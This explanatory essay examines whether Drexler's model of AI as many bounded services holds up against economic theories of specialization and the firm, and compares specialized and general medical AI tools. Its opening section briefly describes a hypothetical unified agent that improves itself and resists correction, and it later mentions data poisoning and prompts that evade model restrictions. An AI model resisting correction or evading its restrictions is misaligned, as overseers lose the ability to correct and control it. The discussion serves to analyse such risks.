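# AI Services and the Division of Labor: How Far the Analogies with Firms, Economies and Modular Software Hold

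## What is the analogy between AI services and divided labor, and what is it meant to show?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could come to perform almost any intellectual task without being a single artificial mind. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In this model, general ability can come from a growing collection of AI systems, each of which does a bounded kind of job on request. Some of these systems build new ones, so the collection can grow until it covers nearly every task. Much of Drexler's case rests on comparison. Companies employ specialists, economies contain many companies, and large programs consist of separate parts. He expects advanced AI to be structured similarly, for similar reasons.

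Drexler contrasts AI services with a unified agent, a single AI system that plans and acts across many domains in pursuit of its own overall objective. Research on AI safety in the 2010s often started from such a system, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known example. Almost any large objective is easier to reach with more resources, more ability and less interference, so a capable enough agent might improve itself and resist correction whatever its objective. Drexler does not deny that people could build such an agent, but he argues that they would have little need for one because services could do the same work.

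### How a collection of services could be general

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His standard example is translation, where the system receives a text, returns a translation and is then finished. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. Drexler sees no danger in that knowledge as such, because training for quality and efficiency would direct all of it at the text being translated. So a service is narrow in the task it performs, however broad the system's knowledge is.

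AI services together become general because one of them develops new services. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a request falls into a gap between tiles, a development service trains or assembles something to fill the gap. The first use is slow and takes a lot of data and computation, but later uses take little. Development is itself divided into smaller jobs, such as interpreting what the client wants, proposing designs, testing them, monitoring the finished product in use and upgrading it.

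Drexler uses the same idea to explain how runaway progress could happen without a self-improving agent. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and that each advance will speed up the next. In this process, stable systems build other stable systems without having to rewrite themselves.

Drexler offers all this both as a description of where AI was already heading and as advice to developers. If companies turn out to prefer unified agents, the description will be wrong, but someone could still recommend services on grounds of safety. Drexler's case for his advice would be weaker, though, because he counts it as a strength that the advice fits the direction the industry was already taking.

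Specialization means concentrating a worker, firm or system on a narrow range of tasks or knowledge. Suppose a hospital sends its scans to an image-reading service and receives written findings. The service is a module if the hospital can swap it for a better one without redesigning its record system. The swap works only if the new service uses the same interface, which is the set of agreed rules for the exchange, including the file format and what a word like "abnormal" means in the findings. Coordination cost is the time, money or computation the hospital spends on dividing up the work, passing information along and fitting the results together.

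### The argument from organizations

Drexler's main argument for specialists starts from the observation that organizations already have abilities beyond those of any individual. A corporation can do what no employee could do alone because its employees know different things and do different jobs, and because there are many of them. Drexler mentions Adam Smith's pin makers here, but he wants reasons that would also apply to machines.

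Drexler draws one analogy from how knowledge is organized. A person can learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering or customer relations while knowing almost nothing about the other three, so different people can learn them at the same time. Because human learning is slow and human knowledge is vast, people have to divide up learning this way. Drexler says that "analogous considerations apply" in machine learning, and that loosely connected bodies of knowledge call for loosely connected learning processes.

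Drexler next considers doing the work once somebody has learned it. He claims that even without human limits on memory and communication, merging the daily work of those four fields would bring little benefit, because the information each field needs comes mostly from within it. Most of what a chemist needs from hour to hour, for example, comes from other chemistry. Someone must manage across the fields to develop and run a chemical plant, but the knowledge this takes overlaps only a little with what each field uses internally. Drexler gives this last point a single sentence, but it matters more than that suggests, because if coordinating specialists required mastery of everything they know, the coordinator would already be close to a unified agent.

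Drexler then turns to the obvious objection that one large system could do the whole task. He answers that such a system would have to reproduce the task's structure internally, and that the only difference would be that nobody could see it. This is the most contestable step of the argument, because it assumes that a system trained as a whole would divide the work roughly as a human organization does. It might instead divide the work differently, or use one internal component for many tasks.

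Drexler's own evidence leaves that possibility open. He cites a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017, in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few small networks picked from a pool of thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialize in what Drexler calls peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. This arrangement made a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity possible, so division of labor can be useful even when no designer assigns the roles. But these specialists were trained together inside one system, and nobody could request the work of a particular one by name. They are not services in Drexler's sense, and they give little reason to expect that the parts of a powerful AI system will match tasks that people recognize.

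Another piece of Drexler's evidence, that AI systems are specialized, is now out of date. In 2019 he could treat this as obvious, but large language models changed that, as he acknowledged in 2023 when he reviewed his model in light of GPT-4 and similar systems. He had expected specialized systems to supply specialized services, but a single model could now translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought his abstract model fitted well, because developers adapt general models to particular roles with further training and prompts. On his revised view, generality makes specialization easier. He also granted that language models significantly weaken his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build than services, though he did not think the damage decisive. After this revision, a specialist may be a role rather than a separate kind of machine,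 and two specialists that work together may be copies of the same model.

### The argument from software

Drexler's other model for AI is ordinary software engineering. Programmers manage large systems by specifying what each part does and how other parts may call on it, and leaving the internal workings to whoever writes that part. Engineers call this separating function from implementation, and it lets one team rewrite a database without disrupting the teams that use it.

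Applied to AI, this approach starts with a behavior that somebody wants and asks what could produce it, whereas the usual approach imagines a powerful system and asks how it will behave. According to Drexler, experience shows that combinations of narrower providers can deliver complex services, and that some of those providers only coordinate others. He expects the result to fall somewhere between a mass of tiny programs and a single undivided system. He also expects the principle to hold at any level of ability, because the same patterns have kept emerging over decades of work and billions of dollars spent on organizing complex software.

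### The argument from economies

Two writers who sign themselves TJ and Rose make an economic version of the case in a series of online posts. They argue in *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm* that the economy is a better guide to advanced AI than the rational agent. A single monopoly could in principle supply every good and service in the world, but no such monopoly exists. Specialization is efficient, so a firm often does better to buy a service than to develop the ability itself. Few companies, for example, hire engineers to write their own internet search engine.

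Economies of scope, the savings from producing several different things together, push in the other direction. A petrol station, for example, already has the building, the staff and the passing customers, so selling snacks costs it little extra. TJ and Rose reply that these savings must run out somewhere, or the global monopoly would have formed. They think part of the reason is that coordination costs rise as an organization grows, until prices carry information between separate firms more cheaply than managers carry it within one. They leave open whether this would remain true at every level of intelligence, which matters because a sufficiently capable system might achieve economies of scope that no human firm can.

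In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler's report, the economist Robin Hanson describes the disagreement between Drexler and his critics in similar terms, as one about how large the natural "lumps" of service are. A lump is a set of tasks that would be much less efficient if split up. Hanson observes that both sides agree people can see and control what passes between services more easily than what happens inside them. The critics expect many tasks to be combined into big lumps because that would be more efficient. Hanson thinks this closely resembles the old prediction that capitalism would end in a handful of enormous firms, and he complains that people who worry about AI tend to dismiss the history of business and software as irrelevant.

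Drexler had used the economic comparison long before he wrote about CAIS. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that programs should buy from and sell to one another. In their design, the owners of a machine charge for processor time and memory, each program passes its costs on to the programs it serves, and the final user pays the bill. Programs cannot read or tamper with each other's contents, a protection they compared to property rights. They foresaw "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", with small programs grouping themselves into the equivalent of firms because the overhead of negotiating and keeping accounts would exceed the benefit of small transactions.

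*Markets and Computation* also lists differences between human markets and markets of programs. For example, a computer can copy a specialized program almost instantly, but an employer cannot copy a specialized worker. The paper says its case "cannot rest on analogy alone", because human markets depend on intelligent traders and the programs of 1988 were simple. To address how much intelligence a market needs, it cites laboratory auctions in which people could only make and accept bids for abstract tokens, without knowing the other traders' preferences. Prices still moved quickly to the level that economic theory predicts. Another researcher, Spencer Star, had run such auctions with simple programs as the traders and found comparable efficiency. These results are reasonable evidence that simple programs can trade a standard good under fixed rules, but much weaker evidence for a market in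 something like legal advice, where the buyer may be unable to judge what the seller has delivered.

### Three conclusions and one test

These comparisons could support three different conclusions:

- **Competitiveness:** a collection of services will do the work about as well and as cheaply as a unified agent, so developers will have no strong reason to build the agent.
- **Oversight:** people will be able to understand and check the collection, because work passes through interfaces that they can inspect.
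- **Agency:** the collection as a whole will not act like one agent with an objective of its own, which Drexler expects in part because services can compete with and criticize one another.

Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another, or count against it. Markets are fair evidence for competitiveness but poor evidence for oversight, because Miller and Drexler recommended them for producing order that no individual could plan or understand. Modular software is most relevant to oversight. Companies are an awkward example for the claim about agency, since a company consists of specialists with limited jobs and still pursues profit.

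*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the general question of how far models of human beings predict what artificial agents will do, alone and together. In this report, an analogy supports a conclusion about AI only if the cause of the pattern is present on both sides. A resemblance between AI systems and human organizations is therefore not enough. One has to find out why organizations divide their labor and then check whether the same reason applies to AI systems.

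This test gives different results for different steps of Drexler's argument. People have to learn in parallel because they learn slowly and can pass on what they have learned only by teaching it. AI systems can transfer knowledge by download, as Drexler points out elsewhere in his report, so the analogy is weaker to the extent that slow learning explains human specialization. His point about clustered information is more likely to apply to AI because it depends on the work rather than the worker. Software modules are an intermediate case. Programmers use them partly because nobody can keep a large program in mind, and that reason applies only as long as people have to build or inspect the system.

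If an analogy fails the test, its conclusion may still be true, but it needs other evidence. AI systems might divide their labor for reasons unrelated to the analogy, such as the price of running a large model on an easy task.

The main challenge to CAIS comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler at length. Ngo accepts much of the near-term picture and finds it plausible that services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything. But in *Comments on CAIS*, he argues that the model faces a dilemma as AI becomes more powerful. The stronger each service is, the harder it is to ensure that any one of them is safe, but the weaker each service is, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. To answer Ngo, a defender of CAIS has to show that services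 of the same strength can be both safe individually and competitive when combined.

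## Why do human workers specialize, and do the reasons hold for AI that can be copied?

The best-known account of why people specialize is Adam Smith's. In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he described a workshop where ten men together made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 per man. They divided the work into about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it and cutting it, and some of the men did two or three. Smith thought that a man working alone, without training in the trade, could not have made twenty pins in a day and perhaps not even one.

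This comparison somewhat overstates the gains from the division of labor, because Smith's lone workman lacks training as well as colleagues. Smith's figures for nails give a cleaner comparison. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and a smith who made them as a sideline could seldom make more than 800 to 1,000. Boys under twenty who had never done any other work each made over 2,300.

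Smith gave three reasons why dividing labor raises output. Practice makes workers more dexterous, they lose no time switching between kinds of work, and people who concentrate on one operation tend to invent machines for it.

Human workers gain dexterity through practice, which benefits only the person who does it. An AI model's skill is stored in a large set of numbers, which a computer can copy. Drexler gives the example of self-driving vehicles, where a developer can pool the experience of a whole fleet, train one system on it and send the result to every car. Developers still have to gather a lot of experience of each task, but a copy doesn't have to specialize in one task to benefit from it.

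Smith's second reason for specialization, that it saves the time lost in switching tasks, almost reverses for AI. His example was a weaver who also farms, and who loses time walking from the loom to the field and then "saunters a little" before starting work. A language model can go from a contract to a chemistry question without either delay. Loading a different model into a computer's memory does take time, so an operator who uses one general model for everything may spend less time switching than one who keeps fifty specialists. The general model still loses some time, though less than the weaver, because it has to process new instructions and background for each job.

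Smith illustrated the third reason with the story of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play. He had found the shortcut by attending to one small operation. An AI developer can look for shortcuts in the pooled records of a task, whichever copies did the work. Smith also credited some inventions to "philosophers", whose trade was to observe everything and who could therefore combine very different things. This argument favors breadth, and it applies to AI at least as well as the story of the boy.

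### The cost of learning a skill

Sherwin Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, found a reason to specialize that does not depend on differences in talent. If a skill costs the same to learn however much it is later used, workers do better by learning few skills and using them a lot. Mukoyama and Şahin (2005), in *Specialization and Human Capital in Search Equilibrium*, restate his point with two tasks and a worker who can train for one or both. Suppose, for illustration, that a working life earns 100 whether it is spent on one task or split between them, and that each skill costs 20 to learn. The specialist nets 80 and the generalist 60, because both work full time and the second skill earns nothing extra.

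Mukoyama and Şahin, crediting earlier work by Murphy, show that uncertainty can change the answer. Suppose only one of the tasks will pay, and the worker has to train before finding out which. The specialist has an even chance of earning nothing, so the expected result is 50 minus 20, or 30. The generalist still gets 60. In this example, the generalist does better whenever the extra training costs less than half what the paying task is worth.

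If the worker is a program with a thousand copies, the extra 20 for the second skill comes to only 0.02 per copy. The specialist's advantage almost disappears, and even slight uncertainty about which task will come next makes the generalist the better choice. Rosen's premise still holds, since training a large model is an enormous fixed cost that the developer wants to spread over as much use as possible. But while a person can do that only by specializing, a developer can run more copies and offer them for every task the model can handle.

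A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to particular jobs, so those jobs share the cost of training. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a separate model costs 10 units per task, while a foundation model costs 500 and each adaptation costs 1. For twenty tasks, the separate models cost 200 and the foundation model costs 520. For a thousand tasks, the separate models cost 10,000 and the foundation model costs 1,500. Drexler's 2019 report is easy to read as predicting a separate system for each task, with automation spreading slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive, which was a sensible expectation when training was cheap.

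Once somebody has paid the 500 to train a general model, each further task costs a tenth of what it did before, so automation could reach many tasks at nearly the same time. Few companies can afford the 500, so thousands of specialized services may all depend on a handful of general models. Drexler's abstract CAIS model is compatible with both outcomes, but the cost of learning no longer gives developers much reason to train specialists separately.

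People also specialize because they have limited time to learn. Jones (2008), in *The Knowledge Trap*, models workers who choose how broadly and how long to train, and describes economies caught in a trap where skilled workers favor broad but shallow knowledge. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, attribute much of the growth of specialization to the growth of knowledge. They use medicine as an example, estimating that no more than 15 percent of physicians specialized in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent of American physicians when the paper was written.

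An AI developer also faces a limit, because the training budget is finite and material on one subject leaves less room for others. But the developer can buy more computers and train a model on many subjects at once, and the finished model does not retire, whereas a medical student has only one lifetime in which to learn. The limit is therefore much looser for AI, and it loosens further as budgets grow.

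### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains why even a worker who is worse than others at everything can have a useful job. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) use the theory to argue that specialization also benefits non-human entities, since Ricardo was writing about countries.

Suppose a clinic has two doctors and needs 10 letters written each day. In a day, the senior doctor can read 10 scans or write 20 letters, and the junior doctor can read 2 scans or write 10 letters. If the senior doctor writes the letters, that takes half a day and leaves time for 5 scans, while the junior doctor reads 2, for a total of 7. If the junior doctor writes them, the senior doctor can read 10 scans. The clinic therefore reads three more scans when the junior doctor writes the letters, even though the senior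 doctor is better at both jobs.

Suppose instead that the two "doctors" are programs on two identical computers. The clinic can delete the weaker program and install a second copy of the stronger one. One copy then reads 10 scans, and the other spends half the day on the 10 letters and the other half reading 5 scans, for a total of 15 scans. The clinic no longer needs the weaker program, because comparative advantage made it useful only as long as its computer could not run anything better. This matters for El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument because most computers can run whatever their owner installs, whereas England, the less productive country in Ricardo's example, could not make its workers as productive as Portugal's.

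Ricardo's argument still applies where that kind of conversion is impossible, as when a phone is too small to hold the stronger model. A human employee can't be converted that way either, so the theory may apply more to people working alongside AI than to AI services working with one another.

### How many specialists are worth having?

None of these reasons determines how far work is divided. Becker and Murphy argue that the main limit is usually the cost of coordinating specialists, whereas Smith had emphasized the size of the market. They ask why the several pin factories in Smith's England did not merge and divide the work further. If merging would have cost more than it gained, coordination was the limit. They admit that the factories might have stayed separate because they made pins of different qualities or served separate local markets, though pins were cheap to ship.

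Their model divides the tasks needed for one product equally among a team of *n* people. In its simplest form, with the level of general knowledge fixed, net output per person is:

*y* = *A*·*n*^θ − *λ*·*n*^β

The first term is the benefit of specialization. *A* stands for the level of technology, and *θ* for how much a worker gains by putting more time into learning each task, which a narrower job makes possible. The second term is the coordination cost, where *λ* sets the level and *β* sets how fast it grows with the size of the team. Becker and Murphy assume that *β* is larger than *θ*, so that beyond some point an extra specialist costs more than he or she adds. Output per person peaks where the extra benefit equals the extra cost, that is, where *θA*·*n*^(θ−1) = *βλ*·*n*^(β−1). Solving for *n* gives the best team size:

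*n*\* = (*θA*/*βλ*)^(1/(β−θ))

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* = 10, *λ* = 1 and *β* = 1. If *θ* = 0.5, the best team has 25 members, who produce 25 units each, compared with 9 for a person working alone. A team of 100 would have no net output, because coordination would use up the whole benefit. If *θ* = 0.25, the best team has only about 3.4 members, and each produces about 13 percent more than a person working alone.

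Copying plausibly lowers *θ*, and with it the best team size, because a worker who receives a skill ready-made gains little from spending more time learning it. Fast communication lowers *λ*, which raises the best team size. With *θ* at 0.25, *λ* would have to fall from 1 to about 0.22 to bring the best team size back up to 25. So the model does not predict whether AI labor will be more or less divided than human labor, because that depends on the size of both effects.

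Doubling *A* from 10 to 20 has the same effect on team size as halving *λ*. In the full model, greater general knowledge also favors larger teams, and Becker and Murphy think that growing knowledge and falling coordination costs did more to increase specialization than growing markets did. A very knowledgeable AI economy could therefore still be highly specialized, as long as *θ* does not fall too close to zero.

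The coordination costs that Becker and Murphy describe apply only partly to AI. Some come from conflicting interests, as when workers shirk because they receive a small share of the output, or hold up the others to get a larger one. Copies of one model that work for one owner have no wages to bargain over. Other coordination costs come from breakdowns caused by poor communication, which can happen between programs as easily as between people, as experiments with teams of AI agents confirm.

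Their example of pediatricians shows another drawback of specialization that would remain with AI. Most pediatricians do not specialize in one childhood disease, although they would know more about it if they did. Parents often do not know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists to get adequate care. Doctors specialize further only in diseases that take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer. A client of narrow AI services would have the same problem unless something with broad knowledge directed the request.

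### Reasons that apply to machines

One argument against narrow work is that it harms the worker, and this does not apply to software. Smith himself thought that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes "stupid and ignorant". El-Mhamdi and colleagues review later evidence of boredom, lost motivation and harm to health, and say that such concerns do not arise for algorithms.

The strongest reason to specialize AI models is the cost of each query. Copying a model spreads the cost of training over many copies, but every copy still uses computation whenever it answers, and a large model uses more than a small one. So a developer may fine-tune a general model, training it further on examples of one job, or use distillation, training a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one. A company that translates millions of short messages could save a lot this way and might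 not mind losing the large model's other abilities. The saving would be harder to get for a job like running a company, where almost any kind of knowledge may matter.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the computation per query without creating separate services. In the 2017 translation system that Drexler cited, a component called the gate assigns a weight to each of many small networks, called experts, and sets all but a few of the weights to zero. Only the experts with nonzero weights run, and the system adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights. If 4 experts out of 1,000 run, the system does 0.4 percent of the computation needed to run them all, though it still has to store all 1,000.

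The experts divide labor in Smith's sense, but they are not services. No client can request one by name, and an engineer cannot normally replace one with a better expert from another supplier, because the gate and the other experts adjusted to it during training. A client also cannot check an expert's work, since its output is a row of numbers that only the rest of the network can use. If anything, the design weakens the case for separate services, because it gives a general model part of the saving that would otherwise come from splitting it up.

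Interference between skills might be another reason to specialize, since training a model on one task can make it worse at another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, by contrast, present Stein's paradox as the statistical case for generality. The paradox concerns estimating three or more unrelated quantities from separate sets of data. Under standard assumptions, there is a method that uses all the data together and has a lower expected total error than estimating each quantity from its own data alone, whatever the true values are. But the error for one particular quantity can still go up, and a hospital that needs a system for only that quantity would not benefit from better estimates of the others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the paradox ignores the cost of computation and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

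They think this last assumption often fails. A model that learns from many sources can combine details to identify a person whom no single source would reveal. Someone who plants false data in one source may also be able to influence answers elsewhere. False data are harder to filter out when the sources are more varied, because genuine data then look unusual more often. These are good reasons for an organization such as a hospital to train its own service on its own records, even when one large model would be more accurate.

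A language model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited, which is another reason to divide up large jobs. But copies of the same general model can each read a part, so the limit is a reason to divide the documents rather than to specialize the models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also connect context to security, since a model that accepts longer inputs gives an attacker more room to write prompts that get around its restrictions.

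A system that does only one thing is easier to test. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Researchers have been able to study it for decades because its job is so narrow. An operator can also give a narrow system only the access it needs, which limits the damage from a fault. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that many important tasks are extremely hard to specify, including translation, Drexler's standard example. Drexler answers that a system can have a strong task focus without a formal specification. That may be right, but without a specification nobody can prove that the system works correctly, and testers have to rely on samples of its output.

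El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialized if outsiders can ask it to do only a small number of tasks, even if it has trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). But several of the weaknesses they attribute to general AI come from having many parameters or very mixed training data, so a huge model that offers only translation would count as specialized and still have those weaknesses. Restricting what clients can request does help with testing and permissions, but an operator can restrict a general model this way as well as a small one.

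### Specialized and general models in medicine

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also use an example from medicine, where nobody would give a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye. The comparison works for doctors because the ophthalmologist knows more about eyes, but recent studies have reached different conclusions about whether a medical AI tool knows more about medicine than a general model.

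*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better than specialized clinical tools. The later version in *Nature Medicine* compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, Gemini got 97.4 percent right, OpenEvidence 89.6 and UpToDate 88.4. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0 percent, Gemini 79.3 and Claude 77.0, while the clinical tools scored 62.6 and 61.3. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

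The study was controversial from the start. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer accepted that general models may well score higher on standard benchmarks but saw "fundamental flaws" in the first version's design and conclusions. Exam questions are a poor stand-in for the questions doctors ask during a working day.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence, and compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They had 149 practicing physicians judge pairs of answers on topics in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written which. Each system's win difference was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

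| System | Win difference, accuracy | Win difference, clinical utility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also came first for completeness, source quality and ease of verification. Ties were common. When physicians compared it with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, for example, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0 percent of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7 percent and had no preference in about 40 percent.

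There are also good reasons to be careful with this result. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and 52.3 percent of the graders had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller, but still present, among graders without accounts. Graders took a median of about two minutes per rating, which is hardly long enough to check every claim. Two physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

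The source of the questions cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. Both also used HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, and OpenEvidence still led on those questions in Feng and colleagues' test, though its win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1. The studies also used different versions of the models and different ways of grading, and either could explain the opposite results. The choice of grader clearly affected the rankings. When Feng and colleagues had the general models judge the same pairs of answers, the models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others quite differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers.

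Even if Feng and colleagues' result is fully correct, it does not show that medicine needs a separately trained kind of AI. OpenEvidence is a large language model, and Feng and colleagues conclude that engineering and customization for a particular group of users can improve a system a lot. They also say that general models could serve similar purposes. This fits the view that a specialist is an adapted general model better than the view that it must be trained from scratch. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), an earlier paper on models small enough for emergency departments to run, noted a lack of conclusive real-world evidence that models trained for medicine consistently beat general ones in daily practice.

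Specialization does not always save money, either. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, a product with separate components for clinical reasoning, communication with the patient and the final summary. It also cites an evaluation of other clinical systems built from AI agents, which were modestly more accurate than plain language models. In some settings, these systems used more than ten times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and took more than twice as long. Whether the extra tokens and time are justified depends on whether patients do better. The journalist Simon Spichak, writing for the medical publisher JMIR, found a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on that question for both specialized and general models.

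## When does a firm make a thing itself instead of buying it, and does the rule carry over to AI capabilities?

A hospital that wants an AI tool for its doctors can build one or buy one. Economists call this the make-or-buy decision, and their explanation of it goes back to Ronald Coase's article *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase noticed that prices do little to coordinate work inside a company. A worker moves to another department because a manager tells him to, even if no price has changed. Economists of the time held that prices coordinate production, but this didn't explain why companies exist.

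Coase argued that using a market involves costs beyond the price of what is bought. A buyer has to find sellers and agree terms for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs, and they include the cost of checking and enforcing each agreement. An employer avoids many of them by making one general contract with each worker and giving instructions afterwards. But management also has costs, which rise as a firm takes on more. Coase therefore expected a firm to expand until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market.

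*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) points out that programs face similar costs when they use other programs. A system that needs an outside component has to find providers and compare their quality, which is a search cost. It also has to verify each result and trace errors to the component responsible, which is an enforcement cost. Bargaining matches less closely. If one component writes dates with the month first and another expects the year first, someone has to choose a format before the two can work together.

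### Why some purchases are riskier than others

Oliver Williamson explained in more detail than Coase had which transactions would be expensive, most fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He assumed that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they cannot foresee everything or write it all down, so their contracts have gaps. He also assumed opportunism, meaning that some people will exploit those gaps when they benefit from doing so, and that it is hard to tell in advance who will.

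Williamson then compared transactions by three attributes. The most important is asset specificity, or how much value an investment loses outside one relationship. A press that stamps the doors of a single car model is far more specific than a delivery van. The second is uncertainty, which creates situations the contract does not cover. This does little harm when the assets are ordinary, since a dissatisfied buyer can go to another seller. When the assets are specific, the parties are stuck with each other and have no agreed way to settle disputes. The third is frequency, which matters because setting up a department is worth the expense only if the firm will use it often.

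Suppose a supplier has to spend 60 to adapt its software to one hospital's records. The adapted software will be worth 100 to the hospital and nothing to anybody else. They agree on a price of 80, so each expects to gain 20. Once the supplier has spent the 60, the hospital can find fault with the work and offer only 50. The supplier is better off taking the 50 than getting nothing, but it loses 10 on the deal. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that expects it will refuse the job, even though the job would have created a total gain of 40.

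### General Motors and Fisher Body

The standard example of hold-up comes from a 1978 article by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian. In 1919, General Motors agreed to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected. According to the article, the pricing formula gave Fisher little reason to economize, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors had committed itself to Fisher and could not easily switch suppliers, so in 1926 it bought the whole company.

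Coase disputed nearly all of this in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). General Motors had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919, and Coase thought it bought the rest in 1926 to bring the Fisher brothers more fully into its management. He found that Fisher had built plants close to those of General Motors. He also pointed to A. O. Smith, which made car frames for General Motors with highly specialized equipment and remained independent. Klein continued to defend a revised version of the hold-up story.

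Hold-up can happen even if it did not happen at Fisher Body. But A. O. Smith's experience suggests that specific assets alone do not force a merger, because a company that wants future business has a reason to treat its partner fairly. AI suppliers that expect to keep their customers for years should have the same reason to treat them fairly.

### What ownership changes

Williamson's theory leaves unclear what a firm gains by owning an asset, because a department can be as opportunistic as a supplier. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), answered that the owner gains the right to decide how to use the asset in every situation the contract doesn't cover. This right improves the owner's position in later bargaining, and so affects who is willing to invest.

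Suppose that, in the hospital example, another hospital would pay 40 for the adapted software, and that the supplier and the first hospital split equally whatever they gain by reaching a deal. If the supplier owns the software, it could sell it elsewhere for 40, so its deal with the first hospital brings it 40 plus half of the remaining 60. That total of 70 covers its investment of 60. If the first hospital owns the software, the supplier has nothing to sell elsewhere and gets only 50, so it does not invest. The hospital may also have to invest, for example in training its doctors, and it has less reason to do so when the supplier's position is stronger. In this theory, the party whose investment matters more should own the asset, and buying out a partner can do harm by weakening the partner's reason to invest.

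### Do the causes apply to AI?

When one company buys AI services from another, the people on each side have separate interests, so the theory applies much as it does to a carmaker buying car bodies. Faster computers do not remove bounded rationality. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward a developer specifies for an AI system to a contract, since neither can cover every case.

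Opportunism matters less when one company owns all the services involved, because there are no separate owners to bargain with each other. An AI system might still pursue something its developer never intended, but merging two companies would not prevent that.

Asset specificity varies a lot. A company that only sends questions to a language model can switch suppliers in an afternoon. If it has fitted its data formats, permissions and prompts to one supplier's system, switching takes much longer. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) argues that AI coding tools now make the software that connects systems so cheap to write that firms can throw it away and write it again. Klein and Wieczorek concede that a firm still depends on its system of record, the database that holds its official accounts or customer files. Moving that database takes a lot of reconciliation and risks trouble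 with auditors.

Williamson argued that uncertainty favors making a thing in-house, at least when the assets are specialized, but in AI it can favor buying. Klein and Wieczorek observe that general models improve faster than a single firm can adapt its own, so a firm that builds risks owning an obsolete model. Frequency works more as Williamson expected, since a firm's own small model pays off only for a job that comes up often.

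### A make-or-buy calculation

In an invented example, a firm can make a component for 100 and spend 15 on managing the work. Or it can pay a supplier 80, plus 5 to find the supplier, 10 to draw up the contract and 30 to check what arrives.

| Situation | Making | Buying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 + 15 = 115 | 80 + 5 + 10 + 30 = 125 | Make |
| AI cuts search to 1 and contracting to 2 | 100 + 15 = 115 | 80 + 1 + 2 + 30 = 113 | Buy |
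| AI also cuts management to 5 | 100 + 5 = 105 | 80 + 1 + 2 + 30 = 113 | Make |

The same technology first moves the work out of the firm and then brings it back. Coase anticipated this in 1937, noting in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work within a firm and the cost of using the market. He said the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organizing. So we cannot tell from theory alone whether AI will make firms larger or smaller.

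Checking is the largest transaction cost in this example, and AI that finds suppliers and drafts contracts doesn't reduce it. If management costs 5, buying becomes cheaper than making only if checking costs less than 22. The example also assumes that production costs stay at 100 and 80, which is unrealistic because AI would change those too.

### Will AI make firms larger or smaller?

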